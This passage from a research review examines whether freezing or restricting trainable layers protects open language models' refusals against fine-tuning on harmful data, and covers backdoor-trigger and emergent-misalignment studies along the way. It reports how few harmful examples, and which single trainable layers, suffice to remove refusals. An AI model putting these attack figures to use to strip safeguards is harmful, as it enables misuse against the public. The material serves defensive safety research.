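These models had refused at least 93% of the requests before training. Only gemma showed slight signs of protection. Its unsafe rate was also somewhat lower with the published band frozen (66–80%) than with the higher band frozen (78–97%). But freezing the higher band preserved more refusals in one of the three runs, and gemma still refused fewer than one in five harmful requests, too few to consider it safe. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neither the refusal rate nor the unsafe rate improved noticeably.

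### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Freezing the layers up to the recovery depth lowered the unsafe rate in all six models, while the refusal rate stayed near zero. The drop came from an increase in answers that contain no stock refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rates as safe. These made up 131 of 1,800 answers (7%) in the unrestricted runs and 535 (30%) with the band frozen.

Only one of these 535 answers failed the paper's tests for repetitive or incoherent text, and their median length was 55 words. Typically the model repeats the request and then comments on it, and about two-thirds of the answers contain an explicit legal or ethical warning. Asked for a program to steal a company's data, for example, the partly frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that doing this "is highly illegal and unethical". A person would probably call that answer a refusal, but the search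 for set phrases does not count it as one.

The refusal rate therefore makes freezing look slightly worse than it was, by an amount that depends on the model. In OLMo-2-13B, such answers increased from 24 to 161 out of 300, but in Llama-3.1-8B only from 12 to 27. Freezing the other end of the network, as a control, lowered the unsafe rate much less in most models, so the position of the frozen layers affected this outcome even at 100 examples.

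One possible explanation is that the frozen layers still pass on a signal that the request is harmful. The layers above them may have learned to stop opening with a refusal, but learned less thoroughly to provide harmful content. The experiment doesn't test this directly. The remaining protection is far too weak to rely on, since between 23% and 92% of the answers were unsafe after training, compared with at most 9% before.

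### Where the damage goes

Lee and colleagues froze progressively more of the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B to see what training would change instead, and measured the recovery depth again each time. The model lost nearly all its refusals at every freezing boundary they tested.

Freezing layers 0 to 5 left the recovery depth at 15 in all three runs. Training could still change layers 6 to 15, and the decisive damage again occurred no deeper than layer 15. Freezing layers 0 to 11 gave recovery depths of 15, 18 and 18. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved the recovery depth to layers 27 and 28. Freezing up to layer 23 moved it to about layer 29 or 30, and freezing up to layer 27 moved it to layer 30 or higher.

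The recovery depth has to move above the frozen layers, because those layers compute identical activations in both models and patching them changes nothing. This doesn't explain why it moved about ten layers past the boundary. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals.

Copying activations in the other direction, from the partly frozen model trained on harmful examples into the original, had no effect at layer 12, as expected for a layer in the frozen part. At layers 28, 30 and 31, it reduced refusal from 93–95% to zero. Copying activations from a model trained on harmless examples into the same layers left refusal at 70–85%, so further training alone doesn't explain most of the drop.

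The shift was smaller in the other five models. The new recovery depth was two layers above the boundary in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi and four to nine in Qwen. A two-layer move is close to the smallest possible, especially since the original recovery depth was near the boundary. The evidence that damage moves to a distant part of the network comes mainly from Llama, the only model tested with a series of boundaries.

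The size of the weight changes fits the same account. As more of Llama was frozen, the total change in the weights fell to 0.55 times its size in the unrestricted run, but the average change in each matrix that could still be trained rose to 1.57 times. These figures are consistent. If only four of 32 layers can change, and each matrix in them changes 1.57 times as much as before, then the total, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is about

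$$1.57 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{32}} \approx 0.56$$

times the original. Training partly compensated for having fewer layers by changing each one more. Full fine-tuning with layers 0 to 17 frozen showed the same tendency, with average changes 1.09 to 1.25 times as large.

### How much harmful data freezing can withstand

Freezing did protect some models when there were fewer harmful examples. The table uses amounts at which unrestricted training already removed most refusals.

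| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, band frozen | Refusal, other end frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The effect of freezing can't be measured in OLMo-2-13B, because training on five or ten examples didn't remove its refusals even with nothing frozen. In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the lower layers preserved nearly all refusals, while freezing the upper layers preserved few. In Yi, freezing either set of layers preserved refusals, so limiting the amount of training seems to matter more there than choosing the right layers. The control compares opposite ends of the network, so it doesn't show that the boundary has to be exact. Freezing Llama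 up to layer 13 or 20 might work just as well as freezing it up to layer 17.

Freezing the layers still preserved Llama's refusals after training on ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When no layers were frozen, five examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals. Freezing therefore raised the number needed from five or fewer to between 11 and 25, but a person who wants to remove the refusals can easily write 20 more examples.

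A provider is more likely to encounter harmful examples mixed into an ordinary dataset. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples in which 5, 15 or 35% were harmful and the rest were everyday instructions.

| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, other end frozen | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 8–16% |
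| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 64–86% |

At 5%, freezing the layers protects well against an accident. The original model refused 92–96% of the requests and gave unsafe answers to 4–5%, so training still reduced safety, but far less than it did without freezing. The trained model also didn't start refusing harmless XSTest prompts.

The model with frozen layers still learned its ordinary task. Its average error on unseen reference answers fell from 1.94 before training to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 when every layer could change. Measured by the midpoints of these ranges, freezing kept about seven-eighths of the improvement. Training only the layers at the bottom of the network gave the lowest error, 1.35–1.37, but preserved almost no refusals. So the layers that a provider would most want to freeze may also be the most useful for learning the customer's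 task.

The authors conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data accidentally include a few percent harmful examples. This goes further than the experiment, because every mixture contained 100 examples, so 5% always meant five harmful ones. The frozen model also withstood five harmful examples when it was trained on them alone. A company with 10,000 customer conversations, 5% of them harmful, would be training on 500 harmful examples. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, freezing would fail badly in that case.

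The results suggest that the number of harmful examples does matter. Fifteen harmful examples among 85 ordinary ones left refusal at 8–14%, roughly as expected from the purely harmful runs, where freezing preserved refusal at ten examples but had failed by 25. The ordinary examples apparently didn't dilute the effect much. Repeating the 5% test with 1,000 or 10,000 examples would show whether this holds for larger datasets.

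Other defences also weaken as the harmful share grows. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), methods that act on a model's weights became much less effective as harmful data rose from 5 to 30%. The paper's own method, SBR, kept the average harmfulness score below 10 even at 30%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning averaged 70.7 in its main tests. So although layer freezing fails quickly, another defence may still withstand such mixtures.

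### The conflict with the earlier results

Lee and colleagues write that the published evaluation of SPPFT, which freezes Li and colleagues' safety layers, used only backdoor or ordinary instruction data. This matches the August 2024 abstract but not the ICLR version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which Lee and colleagues cite. Baek's slides on the ICLR version list harmful data as a fourth kind of attack, and the tests of this attack used up to 20% malicious data.

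The October results extend SPPFT to harmful data, but they also conflict with an earlier finding. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, freezing 18 layers failed when 15% of the data was harmful, while Li and colleagues reported protection at 20% with far fewer layers frozen.

A difference in measurement can't explain much of this. Li and colleagues' harmful rate measures how often the model complies with requests, so it might count some answers as safe even though they contain no refusal phrase. But when Lee and colleagues froze the published bands, Llama Guard classified 66–99% of the answers as unsafe, so the models had lost most of their safety under either measure.

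Dilution with ordinary data is a more natural explanation, but it doesn't seem sufficient either, unless the models in the earlier study were much harder to damage. The October test of the published bands used only harmful examples, while the earlier tests used at least 80% ordinary data. But ordinary data did little to protect Llama-3.1-8B in the October mixtures. If 20% of the examples were harmful, a training set of 125 or more would contain at least 25 harmful ones, enough to make freezing the wider band ineffective in that model.

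The remaining explanation, a difference in training, seems the most likely, as it was for the difference between Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim. Lee and colleagues used the same data and evaluation across their own runs but didn't reproduce Li and colleagues' training. The malicious examples in the earlier study may also have been less effective at removing refusals.

The two teams' control results are easier to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that freezing other layers protected the model less, whereas Lee and colleagues found that freezing the published bands worked no better than freezing equally wide bands elsewhere. But when harmful training removes nearly all refusals regardless of which layers are frozen, comparing refusal rates can't show whether one band would have worked better under milder conditions. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of layers mattered greatly in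 Llama when they used five harmful examples or a 5% mixture.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the choice of frozen layers matters when harmful training aims to remove refusals only in the presence of a hidden trigger phrase. The attack paired harmful requests with harmful answers when the trigger was present and with safe answers when it wasn't, so it didn't push the whole model towards compliance as purely harmful data do. Freezing the five layers whose activations shift most during fine-tuning, as measured by CKA, blocked the backdoor more effectively than freezing other layers. These layers were again useful for learning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, training only those layers gave a lower error on two ordinary datasets than training only the others.

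Lee and colleagues tested the published bands only with purely harmful data, and they tested mixtures only with their own wider band in Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore didn't repeat the exact conditions under which Li and colleagues reported protection. The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to test the published bands with 5, 10 and 20% harmful data, using the original training settings and both safety measures.

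## Leaving only the lowest or highest layers trainable

The bands that Li and colleagues published leave layers trainable on both sides, and the wider bands in the October 2026 tests leave every layer above them trainable. To keep new learning far from the middle layers, a developer could go further and train only the first few layers or the last few. Lee and colleagues tried both on harmful data, with as few as one trainable layer, which is about as strict as placement can be.

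### Two ways around an unchanged layer

A module below a frozen layer can change its input, and a module above it can override its output.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the lower layers of a model produce a harm signal $x$. A frozen middle layer turns it into

$$m = 3 \cdot \max(0,\, x - 1),$$

and the model refuses if the final score is above 2. A certain harmful request has $x = 2$.

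| Change elsewhere | Signal $x$ | Middle layer's output $m$ | Added above | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | refuses |
| A lower module weakens the signal | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | complies |
| An upper module subtracts 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | complies |
| Slight drift on both sides | 1.9 | 2.7 | −0.1 | 2.6 | refuses |

Either module can end the refusal without touching the middle layer, but a small accidental drift does not.

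Let $d$ be the change in the signal and $u$ the amount added above. As long as the signal stays above 1, the final score is $3(1 + d) + u$, so the model refuses when

$$3d + u > -1.$$

Training on harmful answers lowers this sum, while the drift from ordinary training may be too small to matter or may even raise it. Because the example uses a factor of 3, a change below the frozen layer affects the sum three times as much as one above it. A real layer may amplify some changes and damp others.

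The change below the layer can also be hard to detect. If the lower module reduces the signal by 0.7 for every request, the harmful request falls from 2.0 to 1.3, and a harmless one might fall from 0.5 to −0.2. A probe that only ranks requests would miss this because their order stays the same. In Lee and colleagues' models, harmful training similarly shifted the scores for harmful and harmless requests together.

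Ordinary fine-tuning left the harm signal almost unchanged in the models that Cao and colleagues tested. At the end of the request, the gap between harmful and harmless scores stayed at 97–113% of its original size, and it was no smaller in the models that refused less. Activations in those models moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups, compared with 0.31 in models that still refused, but most of that movement evidently didn't affect the harm signal. In the example, $x$ stayed near 2 at that token, and refusal failed somewhere between there and the start of the answer. The probes locate the failure by token, so they don't show whether it arose below or above any particular layer.

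### Four trainable layers

Lee and colleagues trained their six models on 100 harmful examples, placing LoRA adapters only in the first four layers or only in the last four. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 0 to 3 and 28 to 31. The table gives the range over three runs for five of the models.

| Model | Refusal, top four trained | Refusal, bottom four trained | Unsafe, all layers trained | Unsafe, top four trained | Unsafe, bottom four trained |
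|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 93–98% | 70–75% | 90–94% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–1% | 0–4% | 89–94% | 3–28% | 77–95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10–16% | 5–14% | 84–94% | 4–12% | 50–84% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57–69% | 1–3% | 89–95% | 1–3% | 78–94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1–3% | 16–30% | 92–98% | 0–2% | 60–74% |

The sixth model, Yi-1.5-9B, also lost its refusals when only the top four layers were trainable. With only the bottom four trainable, it refused at most 32% of the requests, and its unsafe rate was between 50 and 95%.

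Training the bottom four layers made all six models harmful on both measures. Llama and Tulu became nearly as unsafe as when every layer was trainable, even though at least 28 of their 32 layers had not changed.

Training only the top four layers gave a more mixed result. Five models stopped refusing, and only OLMo-2-13B still declined more than half of the requests. But the unsafe rate was high in Llama and fairly low in the other models in the table. Refusals and unsafe answers together made up at most 5% of Qwen's answers and at most 29% of Tulu's. The rest contained no stock refusal phrase, and Llama Guard did not flag them as harmful.

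Those answers may be warnings without a set phrase, as most such answers were when Lee and colleagues froze the wider bands. Training may also have left some of these models unable to write a useful answer to anything. Lee and colleagues argue that neither kind of training simply broke Llama, partly because it refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts afterward. That is weak evidence, since a model that wrote nonsense would refuse nothing either. Llama's unsafe rate of 70–75% is better evidence, because an answer has to make sense to give harmful help. Qwen's unsafe rate is low, which could also happen if the model could no longer write useful answers, so a provider who saw only that rate might wrongly conclude that the model still recognized harmful requests.

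### One or two trainable layers

The researchers then left only two layers or one layer trainable. With adapters of the size they used, a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 426,000 trainable values, roughly one for every 19,000 weights in the model.

| Model | Trainable layers | Refusal, top trained | Refusal, bottom trained | Unsafe, top trained | Unsafe, bottom trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
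| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0–1% | 2–16% | 63–71% | 79–94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0–3% | 1–3% | 45–62% | 88–95% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 2 | 1–4% | 0–3% | 8–20% | 85–94% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1 | 0–4% | 0–11% | 51–61% | 70–85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 6–13% | 14–51% | 0–3% | 41–72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 7–10% | 20–28% | 0–3% | 39–56% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2 | 1–6% | 2–3% | 39–64% | 88–94% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1 | 6–11% | 0–22% | 29–59% | 69–97% |
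| OLMo-2-7B | 2 | 33–50% | 1–27% | 10–17% | 50–94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1 | 66–73% | 11–70% | 3–5% | 18–55% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2 | 71–78% | 1–3% | 0–1% | 73–86% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 90–96% | 58–96% | 0% | 1–24% |

In four of the six models, training the last layer alone removed nearly all refusals. The two OLMo models instead refused more when fewer of their top layers were trainable. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-13B refused 90–96% of the requests, close to its original rate of 99–100%, and gave no unsafe answers in any run.

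Limiting the number of trainable layers can't explain all of that protection. When only the bottom two layers of the same model were trainable, it refused 1–3% of the requests, compared with 71–78% when only the top two were. With a single trainable layer, the results for the two placements were closer, and the best bottom-only run refused as many requests as the best top-only run.

The OLMo models may just be harder to damage. OLMo-2-13B also kept its refusals after five or ten harmful examples when every layer was trainable. But OLMo-2-7B and Tulu behaved similarly in that setting, since both kept their refusals after ten examples and had lost them by 25. With only the top layer trainable, however, Tulu refused almost nothing and OLMo-2-7B refused about two-thirds of the requests. Lee and colleagues don't identify what makes the OLMo models different, so a developer couldn't know in advance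 which group a new model belonged to.

Tulu also has the strangest result in the table. Its unsafe rate was 3–28% with the top four layers trainable and 8–20% with the top two, but 51–61% with only the top one. So a smaller module isn't necessarily safer, even in the same part of the same network.

### Low and high placement compared

Unsafe rates were consistently lower when only the top layers were trained than when only the bottom layers were. In all 17 comparisons in the two tables with the same number of trainable layers, the least harmful bottom-only run was more harmful than the most harmful top-only run. Refusal rates were less consistent. Qwen refused more often after training at the bottom than at the top, though it also gave many more harmful answers.

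A plausible reason is that a module at the bottom changes the input to every later layer. If it makes a harmful request look harmless, the later layers can still use all their knowledge and fluency to write a full answer. A module at the top can only work with what the frozen layers have already computed. It can lower the scores of the usual refusal words, but few layers remain to produce a detailed answer that the layers below had not started to compute.

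Once a module at the top has changed the first word of an answer, though, the frozen layers process that word along with the request when they compute the next one. They may then continue an answer they would not have started. This could be how Llama gives harmful answers at a high rate when only its last layer has changed. If so, models may differ partly in how readily they return to refusing after a compliant opening. These runs don't directly test either explanation. Patching the top-only and bottom-only models layer by layer would be a good way to start.

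The bottom-only results also bear on freezing a band of middle layers. All the bands that Li and colleagues published start at layer 6 or higher, so layers 0 to 3 stay trainable. If training can make a model harmful through those four layers with everything else frozen, then some change to them gets past any middle band that leaves them trainable, wherever the band starts and ends. Training might not find that change when other layers are trainable too, but it would have more ways to fit the harmful data. Extending the band down to the input prevents changes to the bottom layers but leaves the top layers trainable, and training only the top layers was enough to remove refusals in five of the six models.

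For accidental contamination, the mixed-data tests on Llama also favour training only the top layers, but those tests left 14 layers trainable. Lee and colleagues ran their four-layer tests on purely harmful data, so it is still unknown how training on a contaminated dataset would affect a small module at the top.

Li and Kim's Llama-3 runs with the first 12 layers frozen suggest that placing a module in the high layers doesn't rule out harm from ordinary data either. A module at either end may also be less useful to the customer, since *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that adapters there learned school mathematics less well than adapters nearer the middle.

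### Other tests of training at limited depth

The effect of changing a single low layer seems to vary with the behaviour and the model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied how a student model picks up a hidden preference from a teacher's outputs when the training data have no obvious connection with it. Earlier work on text-only models suggested that training the first layer alone could pass on such a preference, but it did not in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which handles both images and text. Adapters in every language layer had increased the student's preference for pandas, whereas adapters in layer 0 alone changed it by −2.58 points. Both students trained this way still recognized every animal in the test, so damage to image recognition doesn't explain the failure. The experiment covers one preference in one model and doesn't bear directly on refusal, which a change in a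 single low layer was often enough to remove.

In its backdoor test, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* froze only five layers and left the rest trainable. Training was one pass through data built from 107 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that received the worst score. "Shift" is how much the activations at a layer differ from those at neighbouring layers in the original model.

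| Model | Nothing frozen | Five low-shift layers frozen | Five high-shift layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the activations shift most between layers 8 and 14, close to the range of 6 to 14 that Li and colleagues published for the same model. Freezing the layers with the largest shifts clearly helped, even though the layers on both sides could still be trained. But freezing the five low-shift layers also halved the attack's success in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so part of the benefit came from having fewer layers to train. In Phi-3, more than two-fifths of the answers still received the highest harmfulness score.

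When Lee and colleagues froze Li and colleagues' band of layers in Llama-2-7b-chat, at most 10% of refusals remained after training. They trained for three passes on entirely harmful data, whereas the backdoor attack used one pass, and half of its examples taught the model to give safe answers. With enough training, changes to the other layers may be able to bypass the middle layers in both cases.

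An experiment on a different kind of harm, emergent misalignment, gives more direct evidence of both routes and of how training length affects them. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%.

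To prevent this, they looked for internal features that control the misbehaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. At the output of the twentieth of the model's 32 layers, they chose 20 features. Strengthening these in the original model, or weakening them if misalignment had lowered them, made it misbehave, and the reverse change helped repair the misaligned model. During fine-tuning they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that misalignment raises, with $z$ for its activation, the penalty is

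$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; z^{\text{new}} - z^{\text{old}}\big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Movement in the other direction costs nothing.

A strong penalty cut misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suspected that the 12 layers above the penalty were bypassing it, because the penalty sends no training signal to layers above the point where it applies. When they froze those layers, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its original level. This supports the idea of a bypass, though the penalty had reached a similar rate of misalignment without the freeze. The main benefit of freezing was avoiding the increase in incoherent answers.

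Further passes through the data brought the misalignment back, even under strong penalties. It also came back with the upper 12 layers frozen, so its return didn't require changes to the layers above the penalty. Replacing the activations at the twentieth layer with the original model's removed the misalignment again when done at each token of the answer as it was generated. The harmful change was therefore already present at that layer, produced by the trainable layers up to and including it.

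A new search then found other features at the same layer that also influenced misalignment. Penalizing both sets kept the misalignment rate lower during longer training. The layers below had apparently learned to send much the same signal in a form that the original penalty didn't cover. Trainable layers below a frozen band could work around it in a similar way.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method looked reliable after one pass through the data but much less so after several. The OLMo results may depend on the length of training in the same way. OLMo-2-13B kept its refusals when only its top layer was trainable, but that training was just three passes over 100 examples, and someone determined to remove the refusals could train for longer.

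## Where adapters are placed for ordinary tasks and for safety training

Most developers attach an adapter to a model to improve its performance on some task or to make it safer, not to remove its refusals. A placement rule may or may not exclude the layers that best serve those aims.

### Adding refusals to reasoning models

Training a model to reason can make it less safe, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. A second round of safety training can restore its safety but tends to weaken its reasoning, an effect known as the "safety tax". In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful questions paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming. Rank-1 LoRA adapters in the feed-forward networks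 made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning close to the original level.

The researchers then varied the depth of the adapters in the largest model, a 48-layer version of Qwen2.5-14B. They adapted layers 5 to 20, 17 to 32 or 25 to 40, and only one matrix in each layer. They measured safety and reasoning after each of ten passes through the data, then compared the best combinations of the two that each placement reached. Adapting layers 17 to 32 gave a clearly better balance than the other two placements. It matched adapting all 48 layers on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and fell slightly behind on two programming tests.

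Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that the middle layers matter most for balancing safety and reasoning, and they connect this with earlier findings that refusal directions are most prominent there. However, the three sets of layers overlap, and only layers 21 to 24 are unique to the middle set. The result therefore supports a broad region around the midpoint but doesn't show exactly where it begins and ends.

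It also doesn't follow that adapters elsewhere leave refusal alone. A worse balance between safety and reasoning is different from no effect on safety, and adding refusals is a harder task than removing them. Let $s(x)$ be a model's refusal score for a request $x$, and suppose the model refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. A model that learns to refuse properly needs

$$s(x) > t \ \text{ for harmful } x, \qquad s(x) < t \ \text{ for harmless } x.$$

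To stop refusing, the model only needs $s(x) < t$ for every request, which it can achieve by subtracting a large enough constant from every score. The middle layers may be the best place to learn which requests to refuse, while almost any layer can learn the subtraction. That would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that harmful training of a single layer at either end could remove nearly all refusals in some models.

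Small adapters did not work everywhere. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and other abilities. The authors explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an old ability is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $r$ is the adapter's rank, $r_{\text{new}}$ is the rank the new task needs, $d_{\text{old}}$ measures how many directions the old ability is spread across, and $C$ is a constant. Surplus rank does little damage to an ability that uses many directions, as reasoning plausibly does, and more damage to a simpler one. But the failure occurred in a model that was also smaller, so it isn't a clean test of the theory. The formula concerns rank, not depth, so it doesn't explain why the middle layers worked best.

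### Training inside the safety-relevant layers

Safety training can also increase over-refusal. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it by placing adapters only in the layers they considered relevant to safety, the opposite of keeping new learning out of those layers.

They located these layers with cosine similarities, much as Li and colleagues did in the first stage of their search, and chose the block of layers over which the representations of harmful and ordinary prompts diverge fastest. They fixed the block's width at about a third of the network's layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they selected layers 12 to 22, whereas Li and colleagues selected layers 6 to 14. The two ranges share only three or four layers, depending on how each team numbered them.

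The training data contained 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, also with helpful answers. Refusals resemble one another, so the harmful examples push the weights in a few shared directions. The method, called GOAL, takes the ten main directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. For each dangerous-sounding but harmless example, it removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along them:

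$$\tilde{g} = g - V V^\top g.$$

These examples can then teach the model to answer without counteracting what it learns from the refusals. GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful examples unchanged and adds a term to the training objective that separates the final activations of harmful requests from those of requests that only sound dangerous.

The authors tried several placements in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered on five tests of over-refusal.

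| Layers with adapters | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.0% | 26.5% | 55.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| 1–11 | 82.7% | 61.9% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 12–22 | 95.1% | 77.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| 14–24 | 84.0% | 62.4% | 92.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| 23–32 | 80.9% | 56.0% | 90.0% | 81.3% | 74.9% |
| 13 only | 78.7% | 53.4% | 86.0% | 78.7% | 71.2% |
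| All 32 | 95.6% | 77.0% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 88.9% |

Adapters in layers 12 to 22 did about as well as adapters in every layer, and safety hardly changed. The model still answered 96 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests safely, and the number of unsafe answers to 516 other harmful requests rose from about one to seven. In Gemma-7B-it, the same method raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 90% to 97%.

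So training inside the safety-relevant layers doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, at least when 40% of the examples teach it to refuse. A customer's data would usually contain no such examples, and the study doesn't cover that case. Much of the improvement also comes from the data, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples in the same layers already raised the answer rate on OR-Bench-Hard to 66.0%.

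The result for layers 14 to 24 is hard to explain. That block shares nine of its 11 layers with the best one, yet it did 10 to 15 points worse on four of the five tests. It did about as well as layers 1 to 11, which share none of the best block's layers. Layer 13 can't account for the difference by itself, because adapting it alone gave the worst results of any placement on all five tests. Layer 12 may be unusually important, or results may vary a good deal between training runs. Repeating each placement with several random seeds would help to separate these explanations.

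The choice of layers affected how well the training worked, but every placement greatly reduced over-refusal on at least two tests. Even adapting a single layer doubled the answer rate on OR-Bench-Hard.

### Where task learning needs an adapter

If new tasks depended mostly on the safety-relevant layers, protecting those layers would make the tasks harder to learn. In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the single best place for an adapter in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers.

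They ranked every matrix by how strong a training signal an adapter there would receive at the start. A LoRA adapter's matrix $B$ begins at zero, so at the first step only $B$ gets a gradient. Averaged over the random starting values of the other matrix, the squared size of that gradient is

$$\text{PAGE} = \frac{c^2 r}{3\, d_{\text{in}}} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert G_i \rVert_F^2,$$

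where $G_i$ is the gradient of the error on example $i$ with respect to the fixed weight matrix, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to that matrix, $r$ is the rank and $c$ is the constant that scales the adapter.

The matrix with by far the highest value was the down-projection (the last matrix of the feed-forward network) in layer 1 of Llama and in layer 6 of Qwen. In Qwen, this one matrix out of 252 candidates accounted for 15–18% of the total on one dataset. In each model, the same matrix ranked first for all four kinds of training data, and it already ranked first before training began.

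Zhang and colleagues then trained a single adapter on that matrix and compared it with adapters throughout the network. The table shows Llama's average scores after general instruction training and after separate training in mathematics, programming and conversation.

| Adapters | Trainable values | General tests | Mathematics, programming and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 61.0 | 59.7 |
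| Throughout the network | 167.8 million | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| Layer 1 only | 1.2 million | 61.8 | 64.2 |

On the general tests, adapters throughout the network made the model worse than the original, so the single adapter scored higher mainly because it worsened the model less. The programming results are better evidence of learning. The original model solved 56.7% of the problems in HumanEval, and both kinds of adapter raised this to 65.9%. Both also raised the score on a set of harder mathematics problems from 43.2% to about 48%.

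The best location is outside the published safety bands. Layer 1 is well below the band of layers 6 to 12 that Li and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is also far below layers 20 to 26, which Zhu and colleagues penalized in Qwen2.5-3B, another 36-layer model.

Single adapters inside the Llama band did worse. One on an attention matrix in layer 9 averaged 57.4 over seven tests, and one in layer 11 averaged 55.8, compared with about 60.0 for the original model and 63.0 for the adapter in layer 1. Part of this gap may come from the kind of matrix adapted. Among adapters on the attention value matrix, the average was 61.0 at layer 0, 59.6 at layer 1 and 57.4 at layer 9, so low layers still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

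These results support the idea that useful learning is possible outside the safety-mediating layers. But the best location for a task adapter in Llama is also a dangerous one, since Lee and colleagues made that model largely unsafe by training only layers 0 and 1 on harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues measured task performance but not refusal, so their results do not show whether a single adapter in a low layer, trained on ordinary data, would preserve a model's refusals.

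Other studies disagree about the best depth. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that layers nearer the middle worked better for school mathematics. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that training the bottom layers of Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences between answers brought large gains, while training the top layers brought little. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that spreading a fixed number of trainable values over all layers usually gave a lower final error than concentrating them in a few. This result may be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' scores, because a model can fit its training data better and still do worse on general tests.

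The best placement may also depend on the kind of training. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained only a fixed number of entries in each adapter's $B$ matrix. When the models learned from example answers, randomly chosen entries worked about as well as entries chosen by their gradients. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, training random entries brought no improvement, while training the gradient-chosen entries matched an ordinary adapter.

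The paper attributes the difference to the gradients. Training on example answers pushes the weights in much the same direction at every step, so progress accumulates in almost any subset of them. In reinforcement learning the direction changes from step to step, and only weights pushed in a consistent direction make much progress. The freezing experiments by Li and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues used example answers, so their results may not carry over to models that continue to learn from rewards.

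### Rank, target matrices and training length

Besides an adapter's depth, developers choose its rank, the matrices it changes within each layer, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that two well-known methods for preserving safety, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, were tested with different values for most of these settings, different harmful questions and different judges. This makes the two methods' published results hard to compare.

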